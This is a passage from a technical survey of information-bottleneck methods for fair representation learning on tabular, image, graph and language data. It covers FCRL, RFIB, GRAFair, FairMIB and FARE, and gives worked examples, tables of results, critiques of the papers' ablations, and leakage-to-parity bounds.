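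This worked as intended in the experiments in *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*. With a limit of 0.10 on Adult, the estimated leakage was between 0.06 and 0.10, depending on how many steps the adversary took for each step of the encoder. With a limit of 0.30 on Heritage Health, where the sensitive attribute had 18 combinations of age and sex, the estimated leakage was between 0.17 and 0.28. One run with adjustable weights kept more information about the records than the best of 25 runs with fixed weights. A limit on leakage is easier for a bank to state than a weight, but the method enforces the limit using the adversary's estimate, so a stronger attacker might still find more.

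### Comparing the trade-offs

Because a method can trade accuracy for fairness, Gupta and colleagues trained each one with many trade-off weights and plotted the accuracy of a small neural network against its demographic parity gap. They summarised the plot by the area of the region the method could reach, counting only accuracy above that of always predicting the more common label. A score of 1 would require a classifier that has access to every true label and changes just enough of them to meet each limit on the gap.

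On Adult, FCRL scored 0.307, MIFR 0.251 and Moyer and colleagues' method 0.182. On Heritage Health, with nine age groups, they scored 0.319, 0.202 and 0.191, respectively. Three adversarial methods scored at most 0.155 on Adult. FCRL also scored highest on both datasets with each of the four other classifiers, which ranged from logistic regression to random forests.

FCRL's lead over MIFR is partly due to training its codes to predict the same label used in the test, which MIFR does not use. On Adult, MIFR was competitive where the parity gap was small and fell behind only at higher accuracy. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the limit on the rate, which removes useful information along with the leakage. The comparison with Moyer and colleagues' method is more even in this respect because that method also uses labels, but it differs from FCRL in both the label term and how it estimates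 I(Z;X|S).

Gupta and colleagues ran two ablations on Adult, changing one component at a time, which help to separate these causes. When the reward was I(Y;Z), reducing the parity gap lowered accuracy considerably, whereas with I(Y;Z|S) the gap dropped sharply and accuracy fell only slightly. In the other ablation, a decoder that rebuilt the record gave high accuracy but large gaps, and the contrastive estimate reached much smaller ones. Both components therefore seem to matter, but the ablations used κ = 1, so they do not show how much of FCRL's advantage comes from the extra reward for detail at κ = 2.

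Exploring the trade-off with FCRL also takes little compute. Training 30 models from scratch took 6,000 passes through the data. Training one model, then changing λ in small steps with 20 more passes at each step, took 780 passes and gave equally good results.

### Two codes with the same loss

Conditioning on S removes the reward for leakage but creates another problem. Let Y = 1 if a borrower repays and S = 1 if the borrower is a man. One of the two leak-free codes from the previous section, which we call E, indicates only whether Y and S differ. E = 1 for the 25 percent of borrowers for whom they differ, and E = 0 for the rest. Y is therefore the "exclusive or" of S and E, written Y = S XOR E.

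The code Z = E is optimal for the conditional fairness bottleneck at every β between 0 and 1. Since I(Z;X) is never less than I(Y;Z|S), the loss satisfies

H(Y|Z,S) + β I(Z;X) ≥ H(Y|S) − (1 − β) I(Y;Z|S) ≥ β H(Y|S) = 0.811β,

and Z = E reaches this minimum because it leaks nothing and determines repayment once sex is known. Yet the code is worthless to a firm that does not know an applicant's sex.

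The three-valued code reaches the same minimum, although it does predict repayment. It amounts to ranking men and women separately by whether they repaid, breaking ties at random, and reporting only whether each person is in the top quarter, middle half or bottom quarter of their group. It therefore appears in the table as the rank code.

| Code | I(Z;X) | Leakage I(Z;S) | I(Y;Z\|S) | I(Y;Z) | Conditional bottleneck loss |
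|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z = Y | 1 | 0.189 | 0.811 | 1 | β |
| Z = E | 0.811 | 0 | 0.811 | 0 | 0.811β |
| Rank code | 0.811 | 0 | 0.811 | 0.5 | 0.811β |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.811 |

The objective correctly ranks both leak-free codes above Z = Y, but it does not distinguish the useful one from the other. FCRL's loss is also equal for the two codes, because every quantity in it has the same value for both.

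Z = E is an extreme case of synergy, in which two variables together give more information about a third than they do separately. Gupta and colleagues concede that their objective may fail to produce a useful representation when the record and sex are independent coin flips and the label is their exclusive or. But they argue that fair representations would be unnecessary in that case, since a perfect classifier would already approve both sexes equally often. This argument does not apply to the running example, where a perfect classifier has a parity gap of 50 points.

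Some synergy is hard to avoid in a code that leaks nothing. The bracket in the opening formula also equals I(Z;S) − I(Z;S|Y), so when the leakage is zero,

I(Y;Z|S) = I(Y;Z) + I(Z;S|Y).

The label information that a firm cannot use without knowing sex equals the information the code carries about sex once repayment is known. It is 0.811 bits for Z = E and 0.311 bits for the rank code. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out that equalized odds depends on I(Z;S|Y), so reducing I(Z;S) need not improve it. They found no clear effect of β on the equalized odds gap on Adult, but stronger compression reduced the gap on COMPAS. They suggest penalising I(Z;S|Y) instead of I(Z;S). The two penalties in their objective then add up to I(Z;X|Y), the same penalty as in Fischer's conditional entropy bottleneck.

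Adding a small reward for I(Y;Z), as an extra loss term w H(Y|Z), would break the tie, because the rank code then has a lower loss than Z = E for any positive w. But once w exceeds about 0.38β, Z = Y has a lower loss than the rank code, and the original conflict returns.

Networks do not seem to learn codes like Z = E in practice. The classifiers that reached 82 percent accuracy on Adult did not have sex as an input. A likely reason is that education and working hours predict income in the same direction for men and women, so a code that orders people within each group is easier to learn than one whose meaning reverses between groups.

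Both leak-free codes also require an encoder that can distinguish men's records from women's. If deleting the sex column and all its proxies left only repayment and random bits in this example, any code that revealed something about repayment would also leak information about sex. On Adult, the encoder's input excluded sex but included columns such as relationship status, which carry much of the same information.

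### When the label decoder needs the attribute

The label decoder in these methods takes S as an input, so the bank must decide how to handle new applicants. It could supply the applicant's true sex, supply the same value for everyone, or discard the decoder and let each firm train a classifier on the codes alone. The table gives the results in the running example.

| Use of the code | Accuracy, rank code | Accuracy, Z = E | Parity gap |
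|---|---|---|---|
| Label decoder with true sex | 100% | 100% | 50 points |
| Label decoder with "man" for everyone | 75% | 50% | 0 |
| New classifier on the code alone | 75% | 50% | 0 |

If the decoder is also given the true sex, it recovers repayment exactly, as if the bank had released Z = Y, and the 50-point parity gap returns.

Machado de Freitas and Geiger point out that a decoder with a separate input for S allows counterfactual predictions, which are what the model would output if the person belonged to the other group. Entering "man" for everyone is one such use. It restores parity without requiring the bank to know anyone's sex, but the outcome depends heavily on which code the network has learned. With the rank code, the decoder approves the top three-quarters of each group, including every woman who would repay. With Z = E, it also approves three-quarters of each group, but the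 women it approves are exactly those who would default. The parity gap is zero in both cases, so a bank that checked only the gap would not notice the difference.

Gupta et al. and Rodríguez-Gálvez et al. both evaluate their codes by training new classifiers on Z alone. This fits the original arrangement, in which outside firms receive only the codes. But a firm that has the applicants' sex from another source could train its own decoder on Z and S together, and the conditional objective makes the codes as informative as possible for that use.

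## Versions for images, graphs and language models

Deleting a column is not enough to remove sensitive information from images, graphs or text. A photograph can show a person's race, a customer's contacts in a graph can reveal their group, and the words a language model predicts carry information about gender or dialect. Researchers have adapted the VIB and related objectives to all these kinds of data, but they have usually added other components too, which makes it harder to tell what caused an improvement.

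### Images

Gronowski, Paul and colleagues (2022), in *Classification Utility, Fairness, and Compactness via Tunable Information Bottleneck and Rényi Measures*, designed an objective meant to serve both demographic parity and equalized odds. Their Rényi Fair Information Bottleneck (RFIB) minimises

I(Z;S|Y) + I(Z;X|S,Y) − λ₁ I(Z;Y) − λ₂ I(Z;Y|S).

The first term is for equalized odds, because any decision Ŷ computed from the code satisfies I(Ŷ;S|Y) ≤ I(Z;S|Y). The last term is the one from the conditional fairness bottleneck, and Gronowski and colleagues argue that it promotes demographic parity. The first two terms add up to I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y). Dropping constants and writing w₁ for 1 + λ₁ and w₂ for λ₂ gives

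I(Z;X) + w₁ H(Y|Z) + w₂ H(Y|Z,S).

Training therefore needs two label decoders, one that receives only the code and one that also receives S. Setting w₂ to zero gives the ordinary VIB with β = 1/w₁, and setting w₁ to zero gives the conditional fairness bottleneck with β = 1/w₂.

This loss does not penalize I(Z;S), which must be zero to guarantee demographic parity. The derivation requires w₁ to be at least 1, and for all such values the code Z = Y, which copies repayment, is optimal in the running example. This code satisfies equalized odds but has a parity gap of 50 points. The rank code has no gap, but its loss is lower than that of Z = Y only if w₁ is below 0.38.

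Results on the Adult dataset show the same conflict. One setting had 84.2 percent accuracy and nearly equal error rates between the groups (a ratio of 0.97), but the ratio of their approval rates was only 0.42. Another setting raised the approval-rate ratio to 0.94, but its error-rate ratio fell to 0.42 and its accuracy to 76.2 percent, about the same as always predicting a low income on the full set of 48,842 records.

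The method's other change is to the penalty on I(Z;X). In place of the KL divergence, Gronowski and colleagues use the Rényi divergence of order α:

D_α(p‖q) = [1/(α − 1)] log Σ p(a)^α q(a)^(1−α).

The Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and it never decreases as α rises. For the borrower in the earlier training step, whose code had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the KL penalty was 0.82 nats. The Rényi penalty is 0.48 nats at α = 0.3, 0.62 at α = 0.5 and 0.96 at α = 1.8. At α = 0 it is zero, so there is no compression.

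Lowering α thus weakens compression, much as lowering β does, but mainly in dimensions that are already noisy. In a dimension with σ = 1, the Rényi divergence is exactly α times the KL divergence. In a dimension with very little noise, the two divergences differ by a nearly constant amount, so α hardly changes the gradient.

The bank also loses a guarantee when α is below 1, because the divergence is no longer an upper bound on I(Z;X), so a small penalty during training does not limit leakage. Most published image results use α between 0.2 and 0.8. For tabular data, Gronowski and colleagues switched to a Rényi cross-entropy, which remains an upper bound below α = 1 if the encoder's noise is large enough (a typical σ of at least 0.24). But this cross-entropy falls as the noise shrinks, and their network caps the variance at 1 without setting a minimum.

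### What the image experiments measured

Each of the main image experiments left one group out of the training data. For EyePACS, a set of 88,692 photographs of retinas, the task was to detect an eye disease caused by diabetes. The sensitive attribute was skin tone, which Gronowski and colleagues estimated from the colours of the photograph. They trained on 10,346 images of diseased eyes from people with light skin, none from people with dark skin, and 5,173 images of healthy eyes from each skin tone. The 2,400 test images were divided equally among the four combinations of skin tone and disease status.

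For CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to tell older from younger people, and the training data left out older people with light skin. For FairFace, another set of face photographs, the task was to predict gender, and the training data left out Black women. The encoder, an image network called ResNet50 with about 25 million parameters, produced a 64-dimensional code, and a logistic regression made predictions from it. In the table, accuracies are in percent and gaps in percentage points.

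| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EyePACS | ResNet50 alone | 73.4 | 28.3 | 36.3 |
| EyePACS | VIB | 74.1 | 18.6 | 20.7 |
| EyePACS | Conditional fairness bottleneck | 77.8 | 10.8 | 12.5 |
| EyePACS | RFIB, α = 0.8 | 79.4 | 16.2 | 16.7 |
| EyePACS | RFIB, α = 0.3 | 79.7 | 9.8 | 11.5 |
| CelebA | ResNet50 alone | 70.6 | 43.8 | 60.4 |
| CelebA | VIB | 71.8 | 36.6 | 51.5 |
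| CelebA | Conditional fairness bottleneck | 71.8 | 38.3 | 51.6 |
| CelebA | RFIB, α = 0.4 | 76.9 | 2.7 | 7.8 |
| FairFace | ResNet50 alone | 74.0 | 27.5 | 44.0 |
| FairFace | VIB | 73.9 | 30.0 | 44.9 |
| FairFace | Conditional fairness bottleneck | 75.6 | 26.3 | 40.3 |
| FairFace | RFIB, α = 0.2 | 83.6 | 19.5 | 28.0 |

Accuracy and fairness improve together here, unlike on Adult, because the label and the attribute are independent in the test sets. A perfect classifier would therefore have no gap of either kind. The unfairness comes from missing training data, and the experiments provide little evidence about lending, where the groups' true repayment rates may differ.

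Gronowski and colleagues also compared RFIB with an adversarial method, using results from an earlier paper. That method reached 76.1 percent accuracy on EyePACS and 76.5 percent on CelebA, though its CelebA accuracy without any correction was already 74.4 percent, compared with 70.6 percent in the table.

It is hard to say how much of RFIB's lead comes from the Rényi divergence. The VIB and the conditional bottleneck each ran at one fixed weight of 30, or β = 0.033. RFIB also kept one weight at 30, but a grid search tuned its other weight and α. On EyePACS, its two weights added up to 66 or 80, so it compressed less than half as strongly relative to the total reward for prediction, even before accounting for α. Running the two simpler methods at weaker compression would have been a fairer test.

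One comparison does isolate α. *Rényi Fair Information Bottleneck for Image Classification* (Gronowski, Paul and colleagues, 2022), a shorter paper on the method, reports a result for EyePACS with the same weights as the table's last EyePACS row but with α = 0.8. The accuracy was almost the same, at 79.2 percent, but the parity gap was 17.0 points instead of 9.8. The weaker compression went with the smaller gap, the opposite of what the theory suggests. Neither paper reports the spread over repeated runs, so chance may explain some of the difference.

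A second test on EyePACS used 400 images for which a clinician had judged the patient's race. The plain VIB, whose training never used S, had the smallest gaps, 0.5 points for parity and 4 for equalized odds. RFIB with α = 0.3 had gaps of 11.5 and 16, no better than ResNet50 alone (3 and 16), although RFIB was more accurate. With only 100 images per combination of race and diagnosis, differences of a few points mean little, but the ranking of the methods clearly depends on how the researchers define the groups.

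The evidence that the codes themselves hide skin tone is a two-dimensional plot. At α = 0.5, the two skin-tone groups overlap in the plot, while the disease classes remain mostly apart. However, groups that overlap in two dimensions may still be easy to separate in all 64 dimensions.

### Graphs

A graph neural network computes each person's code from their own record and the records of the people they are linked to. Links often connect people from the same group, a tendency called homophily, so the neighbours' records can reveal a person's group even when their own record doesn't. Suppose each borrower's record contains a digit that matches their sex 75 percent of the time, and 80 percent of each borrower's links are to people of the same sex. A neighbour's digit then matches the borrower's sex 65 percent of the time. If the digits are otherwise independent, the majority digit among 15 neighbours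 matches it 89 percent of the time, so the network can infer sex more accurately from the neighbours than from the borrower's own digit.

Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Graph Representation Learning based on Information Bottleneck*, tested the effect of deleting only the sensitive attribute's own column. They used Bail, a graph of 18,876 defendants with race as the attribute, and Credit, a graph of 30,000 credit-card customers with age as the attribute. Links join people with similar criminal or payment behaviour. Deleting the column left the parity gap at 8.5 points on Bail and raised it from 7.5 to 8.8 points on Credit.

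Their method, GRAFair, applies the conditional fairness bottleneck to the whole graph G:

H(Y|Z,S) + β I(Z;G).

The encoder is a graph network, and the label decoder receives each person's code and S. Zhang and colleagues assume that a person's code depends only on neighbours within a few steps, which lets them split the penalty on I(Z;G) into one KL term per person. The penalty limits what each code reveals on its own, but if a bank released all the codes and the links, an attacker could still combine the codes of a borrower's neighbours, as in the majority vote above.

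The next table gives the parity gap in percentage points and the F1-score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds.

| Version | Bail, F1 | Bail, parity gap | Credit, F1 | Credit, parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary graph network | 77.5 | 8.5 | 80.1 | 7.5 |
| Same, attribute's column deleted | 77.5 | 8.5 | 78.5 | 8.8 |
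| GRAFair without compression | 90.4 | 5.3 | 87.7 | 4.7 |
| GRAFair, decoder not given S | 92.0 | 13.1 | 86.3 | 1.6 |
| GRAFair | 92.1 | 1.2 | 87.8 | 1.2 |

The Bail results are the clearest evidence in this group that both parts of the objective matter. Compression alone made the gap larger than in the ordinary network, conditioning alone reduced it to 5.3 points, and only the two together brought it close to zero. Every version had an F1 score above 90, so the gain in F1 must come mainly from the design of the network rather than its fairness terms. However, adding compression increased the difference in true positive rates from 0.4 to 1.7 points.

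On Credit, 77.9 percent of customers have a positive label, so a model that predicts positive for everyone gets an F1-score of 87.6 and has no parity gap. GRAFair's F1-score is almost the same, at 87.8. The ordinary network's lower score reflects a worse balance of errors, which GRAFair may have fixed partly by predicting positive for nearly everyone.

GRAFair's main practical advantage over adversarial methods is speed. One pass through the Bail data took 0.02 seconds, compared with 0.53 seconds for FairVGNN, an adversarial method that left a parity gap of 6.2 points.

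### FairMIB

In *Learning Fair Graph Representations with Multi-View Information Bottleneck*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that a single code mixes bias from people's records with bias from their links. Their method, FairMIB, makes three versions of the graph and gives each its own noisy encoder. The feature view keeps the records and removes the links. The structural view keeps the links and replaces every record with ones. The diffusion view spreads the records over neighbours up to three steps away, after reweighting them.

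The weight is 1 divided by the estimated probability of the person's actual group, given their record. If a record looks 80 percent likely to belong to a man, a man with that record gets a weight of 1.25 and a woman gets a weight of 5. Such weights are a standard way to balance groups in statistics, but FairMIB multiplies the features themselves by the weight. A man and a woman with identical records then have different inputs, and the difference reveals their sex. The bank would also need to know every new applicant's sex to compute the weight.

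A further network combines the three codes, and a decoder predicts the label from the result and S. The loss is

cross-entropy + λ₁ [sum of the three KL penalties + γ × cross-entropy] + λ₂ × contrastive loss,

where both cross-entropies come from decoders that receive S. The contrastive loss pulls together the codes that the three encoders produce for the same person and pushes apart those of different people.

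Liu and colleagues compared FairMIB with seven other fairness methods, including GRAFair, on German credit, Bail, Credit and two samples from Pokec, a Slovak social network with real links between people. FairMIB had the smallest parity gap on every dataset except Bail. On Bail, DAB-GNN, which separates the sources of bias without an information bottleneck, had a gap of 0.9 points against FairMIB's 1.2, and its accuracy was 89.7 percent against 85.6. On the first Pokec sample, FairMIB's accuracy was 66.2 percent, compared with 68.5 for an ordinary graph network.

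The table gives the parity gap in points, with the standard deviation over five runs, when Liu and colleagues removed one component at a time.

| Version | Bail | Credit | Pokec-z | Pokec-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary graph network | 6.9 ± 0.2 | 12.5 ± 0.3 | 4.2 ± 0.3 | 2.8 ± 0.5 |
| FairMIB | 1.2 ± 0.5 | 0.4 ± 0.7 | 0.7 ± 0.3 | 1.1 ± 0.8 |
| Without compression | 1.0 ± 0.6 | 1.3 ± 1.7 | 3.4 ± 2.4 | 2.0 ± 1.2 |
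| Decoder not given S | 1.6 ± 0.4 | 0.7 ± 0.3 | 2.6 ± 1.4 | 2.0 ± 0.4 |
| Without contrastive loss | 1.3 ± 1.3 | 0.6 ± 0.6 | 1.4 ± 0.7 | 2.7 ± 1.2 |
| Without structural view | 0.8 ± 1.2 | 1.2 ± 0.6 | 3.3 ± 1.1 | 3.4 ± 2.8 |

Compression and conditioning seem to help most on Pokec-z, where removing either one raised the gap to at least 2.6 points. On Pokec-n, removing the contrastive loss or the structural view hurt results more than removing either part of the bottleneck. On Bail, the gap was slightly smaller without compression, and every reduced version kept most of the improvement over the ordinary network. Many of these differences are no larger than the spread between runs. The bottleneck contributes to FairMIB's results, but the ablations don't show that it accounts for most of the improvement.

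The figures for German credit are even less informative. FairMIB's accuracy was 70.24 ± 0.48 percent and its parity gap 0.38 ± 0.76 points. These numbers are consistent with four runs that classified every customer as a good risk, which gives 70 percent accuracy and no gap, and one run with 71.2 percent accuracy and a gap of 1.9 points. Three versions of the model, each lacking one of compression, conditioning or the contrastive loss, all scored 70.00 percent with no variation. Liu and colleagues nevertheless present the German result as a 98.8 percent reduction in the parity gap.

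Scores also vary between papers. GRAFair's F1-score on Bail was 92.1 in Zhang and colleagues' experiments and 80.0 when Liu and colleagues ran it.

### Language and vision-language models

The VIB was first applied to text to reduce overfitting. *Variational Information Bottleneck for Effective Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (Mahabadi et al., 2021) used it when adapting a pretrained language model to a task with few labelled examples. *A Differential Entropy Estimator for Training Neural Networks* (2022) describes the aim of this line of work as suppressing irrelevant features in models such as BERT. The objective is the ordinary VIB loss, with a text as X and its label as Y, so it is not designed to remove quirks of the dataset that help to predict the label.

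More recent work targets particular biases, usually by combining the bottleneck with other components. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) studies language models that grade other models' answers and are biased by the style typical of translated text. Its variational method adds disentanglement, which separates the content of an answer from its style, so the researchers included a plain bottleneck among the alternatives they compared it with. Another alternative was vector quantization, which replaces each code with the nearest entry in a fixed list. It reduced the bias most, but it also discarded the shades of meaning that a judge needs.

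*Linguistic Bias Mitigation for Spoofing Detection via Gradient Reversal* (2026) combines a VIB with adversarial training to make a fake-voice detector ignore what the speaker is saying. The VIB limits the information in the part of the network that represents the words, and the adversarial training removes that information from the detector's features. Any improvement therefore can't be attributed to the VIB alone.

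*An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) has the best control for the effect of added components. It reports tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, language models with about 8 billion parameters each. The researchers left the original models unchanged and trained only a noisy layer placed just before the output. This made it harder to extract passages from copyrighted books, while performance on other tasks held up. An ordinary extra layer in the same place helped less, so the benefit did not come only from having more parameters to train. But the unchanged part of the model still stores the books, and anyone with access to it can bypass the new layer.

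The study did not test demographic attributes, which the same design would have particular difficulty removing. The label for a language model is the next word, and words such as "she" or "husband" are strongly related to gender. By the lower bound on leakage, a code that predicts these words well has to carry information about gender. Compression could hide a memorised passage without removing the information about gender.

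Research on vision-language models, which process images and text together, has mostly used the VIB to reduce hallucinations, meaning descriptions of things that are not in the image. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Adaptively Constraining Information Flow* (2025) adds noise to the model's representation of the image and adapts the strength of the compression. *VIB-Probe* (2026) uses a VIB to detect and reduce hallucinations.

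Work on demographic bias in these models often uses other techniques. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) includes two methods for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and neither is a VIB. One of them, FairerCLIP, reduced the largest equalized odds gap on CelebA from 30.0 to 21.4 points in tests reported in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026), while the F1-score fell from 60.7 to 56.6. A VIB for this purpose would have to offer a better trade-off between the gap and the F1-score.

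The models in the fairness experiments were small. ResNet50 was the largest, and GRAFair's encoder had only 20 hidden units per layer. Gronowski, Zhang, Liu and their colleagues all used public research datasets, and none reports a deployed system that uses the method.

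## What a small leakage guarantees about decisions

The data processing inequality limits how much information a firm's decisions can carry about sex, but by itself it does not limit the difference in approval rates between men and women. Gupta and colleagues proved that a small leakage also limits this difference, whatever lending rule a firm builds on the codes.

### From leakage to approval rates

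Let π be the share of men, and let p₁(z) and p₀(z) be the distributions of codes among men and women. A lending rule approves each borrower with probability a(z), where z is the borrower's code and a can be any function with values between 0 and 1.

1. The parity gap is |∫ a(z) [p₁(z) − p₀(z)] dz|. The most unequal rule approves exactly those codes that are more common among men than among women. Its gap is D = ½ ∫ |p₁(z) − p₀(z)| dz, the total variation distance between the two distributions.
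2. The leakage is the average divergence of each group from the whole population: I(Z;S) = π KL(p₁‖p) + (1−π) KL(p₀‖p), where p = πp₁ + (1−π)p₀.
3. Since p is a mixture of p₁ and p₀, its total variation distance from p₁ is (1−π)D and its distance from p₀ is πD.
4. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence in nats is at least twice the square of the total variation distance. Hence I(Z;S) ≥ 2π(1−π)²D² + 2(1−π)π²D² = 2π(1−π)D².

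Rearranging gives a limit for every rule that uses only Z:

gap ≤ √[ I(Z;S) / (2π(1−π)) ].

Gupta and colleagues' theorem has the same structure but uses a sharper inequality than Pinsker's. It states that I(Z;S) ≥ g(π, gap), where

g(π, gap) = (1−π) f(π·gap) + π f((1−π)·gap)

f(V) = max{ ln[(2+V)/(2−V)] − 2V/(2+V), V²/2 + V⁴/36 + V⁶/288 }.

Because g rises strictly with the gap, limiting leakage also limits the gap. However, the proof bounds the gap by 2D when it could use D, which loosens the result more than the sharper inequality tightens it. For small leakages, the theorem allows gaps about twice as large as the Pinsker form does.

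In the running example, the code Z = Y leaks 0.189 bits, or 0.131 nats, and a firm that approves everyone with Z = 1 has a gap of 50 points. The Pinsker form limits the gap to 51 points, which is nearly exact. The published theorem gives no limit here, because with equal groups it requires a leakage of only 0.183 bits even for a gap of 100 points. Replacing the gap with twice the gap in the formula for g corrects this and makes the theorem slightly stronger than the Pinsker form.

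### What the limit is worth

With groups of equal size, guaranteeing a gap of at most 5 percentage points requires a leakage below 0.00125 nats, or 0.0018 bits. The bound grows with the square root of the leakage, so halving the guaranteed gap requires cutting the leakage to a quarter. The table gives the largest gap, in percentage points, that the Pinsker form allows.

| Leakage (bits) | Equal groups | One group is a third | One group is 5% |
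|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 8.5 |
| 0.01 | 11.8 | 12.5 | 27.0 |
| 0.1 | 37.2 | 39.5 | 85.4 |

Moyer and colleagues' codes for the Adult dataset leak at least 0.14 bits about sex, based on their attacker's accuracy. Women are a third of that dataset, so the formula cannot guarantee a gap between men and women below 47 percentage points. A perfect income classifier would have a gap of only about 20 points, because the share of high earners differs by that much between men and women in the data.

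When a group is small, its decisions can differ greatly from everyone else's even if leakage is low, because leakage weights each group by its size. Suppose 5 percent of borrowers belong to a minority, and the code is a single binary digit that is 1 for 74.7 percent of the minority and 48.7 percent of everyone else. The code leaks less than 0.01 bits, but a firm that approves exactly the borrowers with a 1 has a gap of 26 percentage points between the two groups' approval rates.

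Zheng and Li (2022), in *InfoCensor*, raise this objection and propose computing the information as if all groups were the same size. In the example, this increases the result from 0.0097 to 0.052 bits. The column for equal groups then applies regardless of the minority's real share, and the limit is 27 points.

Zheng and Li also penalise I(Ŷ;S), the information that one particular network's decisions carry about the attribute. This is easier to estimate than I(Z;S) because a decision has only a few possible values. The penalty suits a company that runs the classifier itself, but it does not limit what another firm could do with the same codes.

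With more than two groups, the guarantee weakens again. Applying Pinsker's inequality to two groups with shares πᵢ and πⱼ gives

gap between them ≤ √[ I(Z;S) (πᵢ + πⱼ) / (2πᵢπⱼ) ].

For nine age groups of equal size, a leakage of 0.01 bits allows a gap of 25 points between two of the groups. Gupta and colleagues' version for several groups gives no guarantee at this leakage.

The same mathematics limits how accurately an attacker can guess sex. If the groups are the same size, the best possible attacker guesses correctly with probability (1 + D)/2, so a leakage of 0.01 bits limits that accuracy to 56 percent. Zheng and Li's formula gives a limit of 57 percent.

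### Why training does not deliver the guarantee

To use any of these formulas, the bank needs a guaranteed upper limit on the true leakage. The rate of a VIB is such a limit in principle, but guaranteeing a gap of at most 5 points would take a rate below 0.0018 bits per borrower, and a code with so low a rate would hold almost no information about repayment. Methods that target information about sex more precisely use the leakage identity, I(Z;S) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|S), so they need an upper limit on I(Z;X) and a lower limit on I(Z;X|S), which is the harder of the two to obtain.

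The bound on leakage in Moyer and colleagues' method contains the unknown constant H(X|S), so the bank cannot calculate it. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, point out that bounds of this kind still allow comparisons. The bank could tell which of two codes has the smaller bound without knowing either value, because the constant is the same for both.

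FCRL's contrastive estimate avoids the constant, but it can never exceed log₂ M bits, where M is the number of codes in each comparison. Suppose a code has a rate of 10 bits and each comparison uses 128 codes from borrowers of the same sex. The estimate of I(Z;X|S) is then at most 7 bits, so the calculated limit on leakage is at least 3 bits. Sex carries at most 1 bit, so this limit is useless. Doubling M raises the cap on the estimate by only one bit.

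Poole and colleagues describe an improvement that a bank could use because it knows its own encoder. The bank can score each match with the encoder's density p(z|x) instead of training a scoring network. If it leaves the borrower's own record out of the average in the denominator, the same formula gives an upper bound on I(Z;X). The true value of I(Z;X) lies between the average values of the two estimates. But the lower bound still has the same cap, and the upper bound becomes very large if the codes of different borrowers hardly overlap.

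Gupta and colleagues used κ = 2 for FCRL's main results, which makes the penalty I(Z;S) − I(Z;X|S). Even perfect estimates of these terms would not give a bound. For the code Z = Y, the penalty is 0.189 − 0.811 = −0.622 bits, although that code allows a gap of 50 points. The evidence for FCRL's fairness therefore comes from the classifiers that Gupta and colleagues trained on its codes.

A better estimator cannot remove the difficulty entirely. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) prove a limit on any procedure that takes N samples and returns a lower bound on mutual information that is correct with 99 percent probability, whatever the distribution. If N is at least 50, the returned bound is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with at least 96 percent probability. For 30,000 records, roughly the size of Adult's training set, the limit is 25.6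 nats, or 37 bits.

*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) notes that the number of samples must grow exponentially with the amount of information to be certified. A related proof for the KL divergence shows why. Suppose a procedure is given p and N samples from q, and must return a lower bound on KL(p‖q). Now replace q with a mixture that draws from p with probability 1/N and from q otherwise. The mixture's density is everywhere at least 1/N times that of p, so KL(p‖mixture) is at most ln N, however far apart p and q are. Yet with probability at least one quarter, all N draws from the mixture come from q. A procedure that often reported more than ln N for q would therefore also do so too often for the mixture, where that bound is false.

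Leakage about a binary attribute is never more than 1 bit, so this theorem does not directly limit estimates of it. The theorem matters because the identity expresses this leakage as the difference between two quantities that can be large. If a code holds 60 bits about differences between borrowers of the same sex, the bank would need about 90 million records before any such procedure could certify all 60 bits. McAllester and Stratos prove a similar limit for entropy, so the bank cannot get a large enough value for H(X|S) from its data either.

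Estimates without guarantees can still be useful. McAllester and Stratos propose one that subtracts two estimated entropies. They find that it gives realistic values where lower bounds fail, but the result may be too high or too low. Poole and colleagues show that estimates from the Mutual Information Neural Estimator (MINE), a widely used method that trains a network to measure information, are also neither upper nor lower bounds.

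### Certificates from a finite list of codes

If codes are lists of real numbers, hardly any two borrowers share a code. Almost every code in a sample then belongs to a single man or woman, and without further assumptions the bank cannot rule out that the code reveals sex exactly. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by limiting the encoder to a finite number of outputs, called cells. Many borrowers share each cell, so the bank can count the men and women in it.

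Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women fall into three cells.

| Cell | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 400 |
| B | 300 | 300 |
| C | 200 | 300 |

The most unequal rule approves everyone in A and nobody in C, which gives a gap of 10 points in this sample. Approving or rejecting people in B does not change the gap. A certificate must also allow for an unrepresentative sample, which Jovanović and colleagues do in three steps.

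1. They place a confidence interval around each group's share of the whole population.
2. They place an interval around each group's share of every cell, and divide the permitted chance of error among the cells. Both steps use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is valid for a proportion at any sample size.
3. They average the worst values from these intervals over the cells and add a margin for uncertainty about how common each cell is. This margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded quantities can stray from its expected value.

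The steps use separate parts of the data, and together they have at most a 5 percent chance of error. In the example, 99 percent intervals for the three cells raise the limit from 10 to about 20 points, without accounting for the other two sources of uncertainty. With 100 times as many borrowers in the same proportions, the limit would be about 11 points. The certificate bounds the total variation distance D directly, so it doesn't require mutual information. It applies to every classifier that uses only the cell, provided future applicants come from the same population as the sample.

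FARE's encoder is a decision tree, which splits the records by questions such as whether a person is over 24. Each leaf of the tree is a cell. An ordinary tree chooses splits that make the labels within each cell as uniform as possible, whereas this one minimises

(1−γ) × 2p_y(1−p_y) + γ × [0.5 − 2p_s(1−p_s)],

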